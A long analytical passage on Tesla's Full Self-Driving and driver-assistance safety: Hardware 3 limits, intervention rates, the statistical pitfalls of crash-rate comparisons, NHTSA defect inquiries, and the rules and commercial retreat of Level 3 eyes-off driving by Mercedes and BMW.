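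Musk gave a technical reason at the December meeting. Hardware 3 has about one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4, which Tesla also calls AI4. He blamed a fault in a part of the chip that another company had designed, and said the difference should have been threefold. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch stored data. A large network consists of a huge quantity of numbers, which the computer must fetch repeatedly as new images arrive. With an eighth of the bandwidth, Hardware 3 must use a smaller network or make decisions less often, and either is a drawback in a car moving at 65 mph.

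Tesla has given these owners a smaller network, FSD v14 Lite. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that this network "distills" the behaviour of the full version, which means engineers train a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small network can learn much of what the large one does in common situations, but it has less capacity for rare ones, which matter most when no human is supervising the car.

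Tesla has been slower to offer compensation. Teslarati reported that on the company's October 2025 earnings call, an executive promised to "take care of" Hardware 3 owners. In April 2026 Musk spoke of hardware upgrades and discounted trade-ins. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla passed over a question about upgrades that was among the five most popular with shareholders. In December Musk agreed that owners who had paid for FSD could transfer it to a new car and get a discount, but he did not specify the size of the discount, the start date or who would qualify.

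Some owners paid thousands of dollars for software they expected to relieve them of driving. The admission means they have a supervised system that may keep improving, but they will have to buy another car or a new computer to stop supervising it.

### Interventions per mile

The most direct measure of progress would be how far each version drives, on average, before a person has to prevent an accident. Tesla's quarterly letters chart the total miles customers have driven with FSD, but not how often they intervened.

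Tesla credits a new vision system in version 15 with improving the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times, according to release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The notes do not define a critical intervention or give the earlier rate, so the ratio is consistent with very different levels of safety. If version 14 needed one every 1,000 miles, version 15 would need one every 25,000, or about once in two years for a typical owner, and would be unsafe with a sleeping driver. If version 14 needed one every 10,000 miles, version 15 would need one every 250,000 and might be approaching the point where letting the driver sleep becomes a serious question.

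Tesla also benefits from reporting a large number, and no outside body has confirmed this one. The same release relaxes driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, which could by itself lower the number of interventions.

Enthusiasts keep their own count through a community tracker, where owners log their drives. The tracker is independent of Tesla, but its contributors are volunteers, so they are likely to be keener on FSD than the average owner and more practised at supervising it. They also choose their roads and decide for themselves which interventions were necessary. Comparing versions is more useful than looking at any single figure, as long as the same kinds of people drive the same kinds of roads. That is doubtful, because the first owners to receive a version are often the most enthusiastic.

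### One drive across the country

At the end of December 2025, a Tesla owner named David Moss completed the kind of trip Musk had promised for 2017. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD successfully completes full coast-to-coast drive with zero interventions* reports that his Model 3 drove 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in 2 days and 20 hours, on FSD version 14.2. Moss said he had no close calls and never had to take over, even to park at chargers. Elluswamy called it the world's first fully autonomous coast-to-coast drive, but Moss supervised throughout, which makes it a Level 2 trip in SAE terms.

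The drive does show considerable progress. If dangerous errors occur at random, on average once every *m* miles, the chance of driving *d* miles without one is e^(−d/m), where e is about 2.718. With an error every 100 miles, the chance of a clean 2,732-mile drive would be almost zero, so version 14 must have been much better than that on the roads Moss used.

One clean drive of 2,732 miles cannot show that the car was ready to drive alone. A car that makes an error every 1,000 miles on average would still have about a 6.5% chance of finishing the drive without one. If 20 owners tried it in such cars, the chance that at least one succeeded would be roughly three in four, and that owner's post would be the one that spread. Even ignoring this selection, 2,732 clean miles are only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the car averages less than about one error every 900 miles. At that rate,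 an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year could see 13 errors a year.

Moss also had a longer record of 10,639 consecutive miles driven by FSD, according to Teslarati. If none of them needed a correction, the same method gives an upper limit of about one error per 3,500 miles. That record is impressive for a driver-assistance system, but it is far too short to show that sleeping at the wheel would be safe. Human drivers in the United States typically go hundreds of thousands of miles between police-recorded crashes. A route across the country is also largely motorway, where drivers usually make fewer decisions per mile than in a city.

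### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI from 2017 to 2022, has described the development of self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A system that completes 90% of its trips without error has one nine of reliability, one that completes 99% has two, and so on. He argues that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before.

Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of trips without an error is a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it requires engineers to remove nine of every ten remaining errors, from ten in every 10,000 trips to one. To reach 99.999%, they must do the same again with errors that are rarer and usually stranger.

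The table's figures are illustrative and are based on an owner who makes 1,200 trips of 10 miles each a year. An "error" here is a mistake that would cause a crash if nobody intervened.

| Trips without error | Miles between errors | Errors for one owner | Errors per year in a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 12 a year | 12 million |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 1.2 a year | 1.2 million |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | One in about 8 years | 120,000 |
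| 99.999% | 1 million | One in about 83 years | 12,000 |
| 99.9999% | 10 million | One in about 830 years | 1,200 |

Early in this sequence, an owner's experience stops being a useful guide to the car's safety. The last three rows look nearly identical from the driver's seat, although they differ a hundredfold in how many crashes a fleet of unsupervised cars would have. This may be partly why Musk, who drives these cars and watches them improve, has so often believed that the end of supervision was a year away.

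Each additional nine of reliability is also harder to verify. To be 95% confident that errors are rarer than one in a million miles, a company needs about 3 million miles without an error, and the next nine requires 30 million. Tesla's customers can cover such distances quickly, but they sometimes intervene, so Tesla has to work out, by simulation or judgement, which interventions prevented a crash.

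Karpathy's idea that each extra nine of reliability takes equal work is a rule of thumb drawn from experience, and a better method could reduce that work. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement for version 15 but has not yet supported the figure with data. If it is sound and applies to ordinary driving, one release gained about 1.4 nines, more than the whole step from 99.9% to 99.99%. A few more releases like it would bring unsupervised private cars within reach.

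### Who pays for supervised driving

Meanwhile, the supervised product is selling better than ever. The table shows how many active FSD customers Tesla had at the end of each quarter. The figures up to mid-2026 come from Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* and *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). The last figure comes from Teslarati's report on Tesla's third-quarter letter. The shares are calculated from Tesla's delivery figures.

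| Quarter | Paying customers (millions) | Share of all cars Tesla has delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.85 | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.04 | 12% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 | 12% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.28 | 14% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 | 17% |

Tesla's count of FSD customers includes monthly subscribers and people who paid once, but not free trials. It measures how many people have paid, and some may rarely switch FSD on. Their share of all delivered cars understates demand, because deliveries include old cars, scrapped cars and cars in countries that have not approved FSD.

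Most of the recent growth comes from new cars. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports that over 75% of Teslas delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026 came with an FSD subscription, up from 55% in the second. Better software probably explains part of the increase. Tesla had also announced in January that new cars would no longer include Autosteer, so buyers who want lane steering now have to subscribe to FSD. In February it stopped selling FSD outright to most customers, leaving them the monthly plan, which costs $99 in the United States.

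At the end of June, monthly subscriptions were bringing in about $791 million a year, according to Salkunrakentaja. This was less than 1% of Tesla's revenue, but customers pay it every month while remaining responsible for the driving. Musk also has a personal stake in the number of subscriptions, because one milestone in his 2025 pay award is 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Tesla counts supervised customers towards that milestone, so he could reach it even if all of them still had to watch the road.

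## 2018 to 2026: whether supervised cars crash less

Tesla sells supervised driving partly on safety. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, called a car on FSD "10x safer", and by November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Tesla's own data show a gap of only about two to one between cars on FSD and other Teslas on similar roads, and part of that gap may come from when people choose to use FSD. For other makers' systems, researchers have good evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, but little evidence that continuous steering prevents additional ones.

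### What Tesla counts, and what it compares

Tesla began publishing its average miles between crashes in 2018. It counted a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which it said covered nearly any impact at about 12 mph or above. According to Hareyan, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles, a ratio of about nine to one.

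The two figures count different kinds of crash. Tesla took the national rate from crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, according to a Reuters investigation (Carrier Management, 2026). Many of these crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. He warned that this did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, so many of the cars in the national figure lack safety features that most makers now fit.

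In November 2025 Tesla revised its method, dropping Autopilot from the figures and reporting FSD alone, with motorways separate from other roads. It also divided collisions into major ones, in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, and minor ones, in which nothing deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The headline claim became seven times fewer major collisions, although Tesla still used tow-away crashes for the national rate. Because the method changed, the latest claim of nine times fewer resembles the old one only by coincidence. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, tries to rebut the latest claim.

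A buyer deciding whether to switch FSD on needs to know how it compares with driving the same car by hand. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made that comparison in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), using Tesla's motorway figures. Tesla reported 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD, 5 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with the safety features on, and 1.5 million for the average US car. FSD looks 5.9 times better than the average car, but only 1.8 times better than a modern Tesla without it.

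### How motorway miles can look like safety

Motorways have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so drivers crash less often per mile there than in towns. A system that people use mostly on motorways will have a low crash rate even if it does not make driving safer.

Suppose that cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 in towns, whether or not the system is on.

| | Motorway miles | Town miles | Crashes per million miles |
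|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4 |
| Driving with the system on | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.575 |

The system appears 2.4 times safer, although it has not prevented a single crash.

Noah Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, showed that road type accounted for most of Autopilot's apparent advantage. Goodall's 2023 paper, *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used Tesla's quarterly figures from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, Teslas with Autopilot on had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas with only the active safety features on. But in an MIT study of drivers around Boston, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. An older study of 3,500 US drivers had found about twice as many crashes per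 mile off motorways as on them. Goodall used that ratio to estimate what each crash rate would have been on the same mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%, and in a few quarters it disappeared.

Goodall's 10% result depends heavily on that ratio of two. Cicchino (2024) notes in *Convenience or safety system?* that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes, so other roads had about three times as many crashes per mile. Using three instead of two in Goodall's method gives Autopilot about a fifth more crashes than manual driving. Three is probably too high, since interstates are among the safest roads.

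Goodall also adjusted for age. Drivers under 25 crash at about twice the average rate, and they made up 12% of US licence holders but less than 1% of surveyed Tesla owners. Tesla's crash rates would have been about 11% higher if its drivers had the same age profile as the general public. This adjustment helps when comparing Teslas with other cars, but not when comparing Autopilot with manual driving, because Goodall had to assume the same owners for both.

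Lennox, Scully and colleagues at the consultancy Exponent applied Goodall's adjustment to later Tesla data in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (2024) and reached a more favourable result. They found a statistically significant benefit, with Autopilot's crash rate starting about 21% below that of manual motorway driving and the gap widening over time. The widening gap could reflect real improvement in the software, but it could also reflect changes in where owners used Autopilot, because the adjustment still relied on driving patterns from early 2018.

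### Tesla's figures for each type of road

Tesla has since published data that make much of this guesswork unnecessary. *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, gives collisions and miles by type of road for North America from January to October 2025. It compares FSD on Hardware 4 cars to manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The last column below is the manual rate divided by the FSD rate.

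| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 |
| Main through road | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 |
| Busier town street | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 |

FSD cars had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles. Manually driven cars had 12,668 in 25 billion miles, which is 2.5 times FSD's rate. If the manual drivers had covered the same mix of roads as FSD, their rate would have been about 2.0 times FSD's. Road mix therefore explains some of FSD's advantage, but far less than it explained of Autopilot's, and FSD has a lower collision rate on every type of road.

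Comparing FSD with old cars overstates its benefit. In the same data, Teslas too old to have active safety features, mostly early Model S cars, had about 1.18 major collisions per million miles, nearly six times the FSD rate. Modern Teslas driven by hand had less than half the rate of those older cars.

A twofold difference would be a large benefit if FSD caused it. Tesla's advertising is not careful on this point, but its evidence describes the results as associations, not proof of cause, and says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was. Drivers can also switch FSD off at any time. If they do so in fog or when they see roadworks ahead, the dangerous miles count as manual driving and the easy ones as FSD.

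Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. If FSD moves into the wrong lane and the driver switches it off, struggles to get back and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla would record a manual collision. The federal reporting rule uses a 30-second window.

The two groups of cars also differ. Tesla limited the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer, but not the manual group, so the manual cars are probably older on average. Koopman adds that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Missing data could affect both groups, but it makes any claim about the worst crashes less reliable. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months checking the data with Tesla, including whether Tesla had assigned collisions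 to the right driving mode. Such a check can catch counting errors, but it would not show whether the FSD miles were easier to drive.

Most of these biases favour FSD, and nobody has measured their combined size. To explain the whole gap, they would have to double the apparent safety of FSD. That is possible, but it seems unlikely on every type of road at once. A driver with FSD probably crashes no more often than a driver without it, and perhaps less often, though these data are not enough to establish how much less.

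Tesla's European figures show how much early results can change. In July 2026 Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five countries (Thai 2026). EVwire reported that the ratio had fallen to 4.1 by 102 million kilometres. If the manual collision rate stayed the same, the ratio for the additional 37 million kilometres was about 3.

### Automatic braking works, but does continuous steering?

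Most cars with Level 2 systems also have automatic emergency braking, so if they crash less than older or cheaper cars, the reason may be the braking rather than the steering. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), tried to separate the two effects by comparing cars of the same model with different equipment.

In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles (IIHS, 2024). Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced claims any further. Among BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, those with collision warning and automatic braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's Level 2 system brought no further significant reduction.

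The 25% may overstate the benefit of adaptive cruise control. Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which may explain the extra benefit. Their emergency braking combined a camera with radar and worked at any speed on some models, while the radar-only version stopped working above 35 mph.

HLDI's claims data also did not show whether a system was on at the time of a crash, and it included bumps in car parks. If steering assistance prevented 20% of crashes while it was on, but drivers used it for only a tenth of their miles, total crashes would fall by just 2%, which could easily go unnoticed in claims data. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and counted only the types of crash that a Level 2 system might prevent. She estimated the miles each group drove from odometer readings,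 and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

The system at first appeared to work on the Rogue. These are the reductions in crashes where the Rogue rear-ended another vehicle, compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features.

| Equipment | Fewer rear-end crashes |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | 49% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% |
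| ProPILOT Assist | 62% |

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention also had lane departure crashes 44% less often. But Cicchino found an equally large apparent benefit on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where few drivers would switch the system on and its steering works only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crashes was greatest after dark. She found no significant effect on lane departure crashes for the BMWs.

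Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that these systems prevent crashes. Lennox and colleagues reviewed much of the same research and concluded that every statistically significant result pointed towards fewer crashes. They differ mainly because they relied on different comparisons. Lennox and colleagues included HLDI's results comparing cars that had a complete Level 2 package with cars that didn't, and the package usually includes better braking. Cicchino looked at what the steering added when a car already had the braking. Only Cicchino's comparison helps answer whether a person should let the car steer, though the other might matter to a buyer choosing between two cars.

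Neither side has good data on newer hands-free systems. A University of Michigan study compared driving with GM's Super Cruise on and off, but it had only eight relevant crashes, far too few to detect a difference. The cars in Cicchino's study were five to 11 years old when she published it, and their systems required hands on the wheel, so her results cannot rule out a benefit from FSD or the latest BlueCruise. They do show that a 62% reduction can appear in careful data even when the system didn't cause it. Nobody has yet checked whether Tesla's figures also show a "benefit" where FSD could not have provided one.

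### The federal crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated cars. The order covers both supervised Level 2 systems and cars designed to drive themselves, if the system was on at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA has amended the order several times, and in June 2025 it narrowed which Level 2 crashes makers have to report, so counts from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

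The order gives investigators early notice of a possible defect, and both of the FSD inquiries described below drew on it. The reports it collects cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, because companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them with the system on. A maker with a thousand reports over ten billion miles has fewer reports per mile than one with ten reports over ten million miles.

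Carmakers also differ in how they learn of crashes. Tesla's cars send data automatically, while other companies may depend on customers to tell them. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash from an owners' forum. Streetsblog California's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) identified this difference as a likely distortion when NHTSA first published the counts. Tesla's large share of the reports may therefore partly reflect better reporting.

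Missing mileage data limits Motorhead's analysis. From January to September 2026, Motorhead counted 950 crashes with deployed airbags in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was on: 536 on motorways, up 160% from the year before, and 414 elsewhere, up 186%. If owners drove 2.7 times as many miles with the system on, the crash rate would have stayed about the same. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles, and also points to worsening figures in Tesla's own reports. But the share of FSD miles driven in towns rose from 36% to 42% in under a year. At Tesla's 2025 rates, that shift would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7% even if the software stayed the same. The mix of roads, which made Autopilot look safer than it was, can therefore make FSD look as if it is getting worse.

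Tesla withholds, as confidential business information, details that would let outsiders check more of this. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) describes it as the only company that regularly does so. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require every maker to report its mileage, fleet size and road type, along with the method behind any public safety claim.

### Poor visibility

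NHTSA can find a defect without a crash rate, because a car that crashes less often than average can still have a specific fault that endangers people. The agency has two major inquiries into such faults in FSD.

NHTSA opened inquiry PE24031 in October 2024, after four crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. The fatal crash was in November 2023. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the inquiry, lists nine crashes. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the impaired view or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle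 ahead or never detected it. Drivers need the car to warn them because, even when they can see fog thickening, they may not know how much of the cameras' view is lost.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also believed its count of crashes might be incomplete, because limits in how Tesla labelled its data made it hard to consistently identify crashes that happened with FSD on.

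On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002). According to Newsday (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and is the stage that can lead to a recall. Marquette (2026) explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* that if NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla declines to recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall.

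### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

NHTSA opened PE25012 on 7 October 2025 to investigate cars that broke traffic law with FSD on. The inquiry covered about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two common patterns. Some cars drove through red lights, and six of these cases ended in a crash with other vehicles at the junction. Others entered lanes for oncoming traffic, for instance by crossing a double yellow line or turning into a road past wrong-way signs.

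Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there, but that does not show how many other junctions have the same features.

In at least some cases, the car stopped at a red light and then drove off while it was still red. This is hard to supervise because a driver who sees the car brake has good reason to think it has recognised the light, and may have only a second or two to react when it pulls away. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene, as well as whether FSD broke the law. After the Williston crash, the agency had accepted that the driver was there to catch what the car missed, but it is now asking whether an attentive driver could have done so in these cases.

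Both inquiries were still active in late May 2026, along with the one into whether Tesla's 2023 recall had worked, Carrier Management reported.

Fifty-eight reports are very few compared with the billions of miles that owners have driven with FSD, so they do not contradict Tesla's crash rates. However, many owners who stopped the car in time will not have reported it. Average crash rates do not show how FSD fails, but the inquiries provide evidence about this.

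### Car and driver together

All these crash rates are for cars with a person watching the road. When FSD drifts towards a cyclist and the driver steers away, Tesla counts the mile as crash-free. The rate depends on both how often the software makes errors and how often the driver fails to correct them, and counting crashes cannot separate the two.

In Tesla's 2025 data, cars using FSD had about 0.2 major collisions per million miles. If we assume for simplicity that each collision was a software error that the driver missed, cars whose software makes errors at very different rates could have the same crash rate, depending on how many of those errors drivers catch.

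| Share of dangerous errors the driver misses | Dangerous errors per million miles | Compared with manual driving on the same roads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | About 50 times as many |
| 10% | 2 | About 5 times as many |
| 50% | 0.4 | About the same |

If the driver were asleep, the car in the bottom row would be about as safe as a person driving a modern Tesla, while the car in the top row would be dangerous. Accounting for the collisions that other road users cause would lower the figures in the middle column, but it would not help determine which row is right.

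Crash rates leave out the errors that drivers corrected in time, and the little evidence about those errors is not reassuring. Reuters interviewed nine people who had labelled driving videos for Tesla. Two said they had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians on a crossing. Screens in their office showed the miles between interventions, which one former employee said "would go up and down like the stock market". Reuters did not see the videos. The workers saw clips that Tesla had picked out for attention, so they would naturally form a poor opinion of the software.

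In its evidence to European regulators, Tesla argues that they should not judge FSD on its driving alone, because the driver's ability to take over is part of what makes it safe. This is a fair argument for approving a supervised system. Tesla's executives also imply that the car is ready to drive without a supervisor when they call FSD safer than a human driver, but by the same reasoning, collision figures from supervised driving cannot show this. Waymo's record in taxis without drivers is a different kind of evidence, because only driving with nobody ready to intervene can test the claim directly.

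## 2021 to 2026: cars that let the driver look away

Level 3 seemed the natural next product for makers that already sold supervised driving. They could start with cars that watched the road themselves in motorway traffic jams, the easiest conditions, then raise the speed and add roads as the technology improved. The first international rules for Level 3 and the first car to offer it both arrived in early 2021. Five years later, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the only makers selling Level 3 in Germany, dropped it from their new models.

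### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The United States is not a party. A carmaker that gets a car approved in one participating country can generally sell it in the others without repeating the tests.

The regulation covers motorway-type roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. It originally limited eyes-off driving to 60 km/h (37 mph). In June 2022 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). A car that drives itself above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, so it can reach the hard shoulder.

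The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the system to handle every situation while it is on, including its own failures. For situations without a specific test, it must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. Ford's hands-free system would fail that requirement because it could ignore a stopped car when travelling above 65 mph.

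The driver may look away but must stay available. The car asks the driver to take over if they unfasten the seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, every 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns the driver and, within 15 more seconds, asks them to take over.

Each car also carries a recorder that logs when the system was on, when and why it asked the driver to take over, and how the driver switched it off. Each entry includes the software version and the time, accurate to within a second. The data must survive a serious crash so investigators can tell whether the person or the system was driving.

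### A handover at 130 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h while the driver watches a film on its screen. The car needs the driver to take over, but the driver never responds. The table uses the regulation's minimum times and assumes steady braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most a car should normally aim for in such a stop.

| Seconds after the request | Distance covered | What happens |
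|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The car stops the film, tells the driver to take the wheel, and adds a sound or vibration. It goes on driving |
| 4 | 144 metres | By now the warning must be stronger and include something the driver can feel |
| 10 | 361 metres | The car may begin its stop, with its hazard lights on |
| 19 | 524 metres | The car is stationary, and the driver must restart it before using the system again |

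Changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder would take longer. If the driver takes the wheel, the car checks that they are looking at the road or the mirrors before it hands over control. This is meant to prevent a driver from taking over while still watching a film.

The ten seconds are useful when the problem can be predicted well in advance, such as a motorway exit on the car's map, or when a minor fault leaves the car able to keep driving. For predictable problems, the regulation requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it could stop before reaching them. After a severe fault, the car may begin stopping immediately.

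A car cannot give the driver ten seconds to take over when it has only just detected an obstacle. At 130 km/h its sensors must have a range of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds. Braking takes 130 metres at 5 metres per second squared, the deceleration used to set that minimum range. That leaves about half a second before the car must start braking, so it cannot wait for the driver, who can help only with problems that develop more slowly.

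Carmakers began with traffic jams because the same sequence takes about 14 seconds and 200 metres at 60 km/h, and the cars behind are moving slowly too.

### Spare brakes, steering and power

If the steering motor fails in a Level 2 car, the driver steers by hand. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, so the car must still steer and brake after a part has failed. It needs a backup for each, with a separate power supply so that one electrical fault cannot disable both the main system and its backup. The backup may have to work for only 20 seconds, but the maker must fit it to every car and show that it will work.

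Mercedes' newest Level 2 system already has a lidar sensor and a powerful central computer. To reach Level 3, it mainly needs fully duplicated steering, braking and power, according to WardsAuto. The Chinese maker Changan duplicates seven functions in its Level 3 car, including sensing, communication and the controls the driver uses, according to People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. A rival car from BAIC's Arcfox brand has 34 sensors, three of them lidars.

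Higher speeds add to the cost because the sensors need a longer range. The regulation's minimum is 46 metres at 60 km/h, 90 metres at 100 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. The required range more than triples when the speed slightly more than doubles, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed.

### Three makers and few known buyers

In March 2021, Honda became the first carmaker to offer a car that let the driver look away from the road, with 100 Legend saloons available in Japan by lease only. Mercedes followed in Germany in May 2022 with Drive Pilot, and BMW in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3.

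| System | Where | Main limits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan | Congested motorways, up to 50 km/h | 11 million yen for the whole car |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Germany | Motorways, up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | €5,000 before tax on the S-Class |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | California and Nevada | Approved freeways, daylight, up to 40 mph | $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | Motorways, up to 60 km/h, day or night | €6,000 with tax |

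Mercedes' launch announcement, reprinted in Automotive World's *Conditionally automated driving*, gives the German price for Drive Pilot. Carscoops reported that the later increase in top speed to 95 km/h (59 mph) applied only in Germany. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) gives BMW's terms and suggests that drivers could edit emails or stream videos in slow traffic.

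Bad weather and road construction ruled out many more trips. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) did not permit Drive Pilot to be used in construction zones, heavy rain or heavy fog. Owners also had to watch a training video before Mercedes would activate the system. BMWBlog reported that BMW's system did not work in rain, in construction zones or in wintry conditions below 3°C.

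Neither German maker has published sales figures. The best evidence comes from state records that Fortune obtained for *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* (2024). On 11 April 2024, about four months after sales began, California had 65 equipped cars on offer, and a dealer sold one of them after that date. This early count from one state does not show how many people bought the system later or in Germany.

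A rough calculation shows why demand might be low. A commuter who spent 20 minutes in suitable traffic on each of 220 working days could look away for about 73 hours a year. At $2,500 a year, each of those hours would cost about $34, or about $68 if darkness, rain or roadworks ruled out half of the days. The driver would also have to take over whenever the jam cleared.

### Mercedes and BMW withdraw

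In January 2026 it emerged that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* called the system "temporarily scrapped". Without it, American buyers had no new private car that let them look away from the road. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed both the system's value to customers and US regulation, which required it to seek approval state by state. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cited rising costs and supplier changes.

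BMW confirmed in March that the revised 7 Series would not have Personal Pilot L3, because too few customers had ordered it to make it profitable. Lidar, powerful computers and extra validation added to its costs, according to Carscoops.

BMW's own Level 2 system competed strongly with its Level 3 option. The Level 2 system costs €1,450 on the new iX3, while the Level 3 option cost €5,110 at the end of its run. It allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h and works with traffic lights in towns. Buyers could therefore pay less for help on far more of their journeys, provided they watched the road. The Level 3 package also included a hands-free Level 2 system, as BMW Group announced in 2024, so its extra benefit was permission to look away in slow motorway traffic.

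Both companies say they have not given up on higher levels of automation. Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, and BMW says it will return when it has a viable business model. They cite money and regulation as their reasons for pulling back and don't mention drivers failing to take over. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), an analyst's note, treats that account as incomplete and says BMW's system left the handover problem "managed rather than solved".

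### Whether to skip Level 3

Google had decided by 2013 that it should not depend on a person to return to driving at short notice. By that reasoning, a maker should not let drivers look away until its car can finish the trip, or at least reach a safe place, without them. The takeover studies give this view some support, because the slowest drivers needed far longer than the regulation's ten-second minimum.

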